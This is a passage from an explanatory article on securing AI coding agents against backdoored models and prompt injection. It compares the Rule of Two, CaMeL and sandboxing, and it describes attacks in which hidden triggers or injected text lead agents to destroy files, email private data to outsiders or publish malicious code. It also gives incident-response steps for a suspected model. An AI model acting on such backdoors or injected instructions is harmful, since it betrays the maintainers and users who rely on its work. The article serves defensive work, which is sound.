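| Isolated execution | Protects the rest of the machine and later sessions | Confines accidental damage to a disposable copy | Also stops injected instructions from persisting in settings | Setup work, and some local tools and files are missing |
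| Default-deny network | Blocks downloads from and leaks to unlisted addresses | Little effect | Also keeps out hostile pages on unlisted sites | The agent can't search freely |
| Secrets out of reach | Leaves little of lasting value to steal | Prevents accidental leaks in code or logs | As for a backdoor | Extra software, and tools that expect stored passwords need changes |
| Separate publishing rights | Stops the agent from releasing its own code | Stops a faulty release from going out unattended | As for a backdoor | Slower releases |
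| Human review of releases | Catches obvious flaws, may miss subtle ones | Likely to catch a broad decline in quality | As for a backdoor | Reviewers' time and attention |

### Rules that depend on a sound model

Much advice about agents focuses on text from outsiders. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

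The trifecta concerns data theft, so it doesn't fully cover supply chain attacks. An open-source team might have no private data in its repository, yet hostile text could still lead its agent to release malicious code.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this better. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Publishing rights surely count as access to a sensitive system, so the example team's unsupervised agent has all three and breaks the rule.

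Meta gives the example of a hypothetical internal coding agent that can access and change production systems with as little human intervention as possible. The agent satisfies Meta's rule because it reads only material from trusted authors. If its model has a backdoor, however, the trigger could be a date, as in SilentCall, or an ordinary file path, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, so no outsider has to send the agent anything. This kind of backdoor needs only properties B and C, which the agent still has, whereas an injection also needs A.

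Starting a new session doesn't help either, because it runs on the same weights.

Meta designed the rule for prompt injection and states that it doesn't replace least privilege or protect against every other threat. The rule also partly protects against backdoors if the team removes B or C, since a compromised model can do much less harm if it can't reach anything sensitive or can't act on it. A team that can't vouch for its model should therefore prefer to remove one of those two. Filtering the inputs helps only against backdoors whose triggers have to come from outside.

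CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, goes further by splitting the agent's work between two models. As Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.

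Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads the notes, but it could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can block the message or require the user to confirm it.

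This gives much firmer protection than training a model to ignore hostile instructions, but it has to cover the whole system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents that each used CaMeL. One agent's untrusted output became part of the next agent's instructions, and an injection in a database led the last agent to email private data to an outsider. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% when the agents also separated instructions from untrusted data in their messages to each other. That last version completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

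CaMeL is also awkward for programming, because an agent often has to read an error before deciding what to do next. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of confirming actions. The Sophos article found no mainstream harness that had adopted the design.

If the privileged model has a backdoor, it can write the harmful step into the plan itself, leaving no hostile text for the interpreter to track. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to check plans before they run. It trusts any fixed value the model writes into the plan, so an attacker's address written there would pass a check of its origin. The paper notes that CaMeL's policies can still block some actions when the plan is corrupt. A policy that permits email only to listed addresses, or one that never lets the agent publish, would work no matter who wrote the plan.

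A compromised chat template causes a similar problem. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), its hidden text occupies the same position as the developer's instructions, so defences that filter user messages and retrieved material miss it.

### The example team's agent

The example team should first discard the stranger's adapter. It can then give the agent a new virtual machine for each task, with a copy of the repository and no credentials. The machine can reach only the model server and a mirror of team-approved packages. When the agent finishes, a small service outside the machine turns the changed files into a pull request, using a token the agent can't access. The service rejects changes to the release workflow and to agents' settings files. Only maintainers can change the version number, and a second maintainer approves each release.

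The three Kerkoporta attacks would now do much less damage. A backdoor that destroys files would destroy only a disposable copy. One that leaks the user's activity would have access to little of it and nowhere to send it, and one that lets an outsider in would have no network route to that outsider. A hostile bug report could still lead to a bad pull request, but it could no longer trigger a release on its own.

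The tests for a pull request run the agent's code outside the virtual machine, so they need similar isolation and must have no access to publishing credentials. A developer who tries the code on a laptop takes the same risk, and so does everyone who later installs the package.

The main limit of isolation is that it protects the team's machines while the agent works but doesn't stop a subtle flaw in an approved pull request from shipping with the product. Only review and testing of the code can do that. NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance explicitly excludes the risk of manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility.

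The arrangement is somewhat inconvenient for the team. If the team publishes weekly and each review takes half an hour, it will spend 26 hours a year on reviews. That is reasonable for a package that thousands of projects install. A team using an agent for throwaway prototypes could reasonably keep the isolation and skip the second approval.

### What to do when a model is suspected

If a maintainer finds that the agent added an unexplained network request to a pull request, the team should stop every agent that uses the model and block further releases, without waiting to prove there is a backdoor. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends deciding in advance who has the authority to take a model offline. Nobody on the original team had that authority, so the agent could have kept working while people argued.

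The team should next revoke every credential the agent could have reached, including any it apparently never used, because a stolen token keeps working after the agent stops. The team should do this from a machine the agent never touched, and check each account for keys or permissions an attacker might have added.

The team also has to preserve the evidence before an automatic clean-up deletes the virtual machine. This evidence includes the exact weights, adapter, tokenizer, chat template and harness, along with the settings, the tool calls and everything the agent read. With a hosted model, the team can save the version name, request identifiers and times, and ask the provider to keep its own records. Deleting the suspect model immediately would make the cause much harder to establish.

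With those records, investigators can replay the session in isolation, several times with the suspect model and several times with a clean one. If only the suspect model repeats the harmful action, its weights or template are a likely cause. If both repeat it, hostile text is the more likely cause. If neither does, the cause is still unknown, because the trigger may have been a date or some other condition that the replay didn't reproduce.

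The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring a compromised model from a trusted baseline and validating it before redeployment. Restoring an earlier version is enough if the fault came from a recent update, but not if the original download contained a backdoor, which retraining may not remove. After a prompt injection, the team has to remove the hostile text and restrict the agent before restarting it.

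Replacing a compromised model does not remove the flaws it has already added to the code. The team therefore has to review everything the model produced since it came into use, or since the last date it was demonstrably sound. This includes dependencies, build scripts, settings, documentation and any session records the team saved as training data.

If a suspect model had 15 changes merged each week for six months, the team would have 390 to review, which would take 130 hours at 20 minutes each. The team could begin with released code that handles passwords or outside input, and with anything that affects the build. Some changes might be quicker to rewrite than to prove safe. The suspect model should have no part in the review. Another model can help find suspicious changes, but its approval isn't enough to show that the code is safe.

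The team can do the review only if it can tell which changes came from the agent. Each commit should record the model version and the session that produced it, and the team should keep those records for as long as it supports the code. Developers may have since copied a flawed function elsewhere or built on it, so reverting the original commit may miss copies or break later work.

Users who installed an affected release still have the flaw after the team repairs the repository. The team has to publish a corrected version, mark or withdraw the affected ones, and tell the projects that depend on them. If a release may have stolen users' credentials, they also have to replace those credentials, because updating the software doesn't stop an attacker from using the stolen ones.
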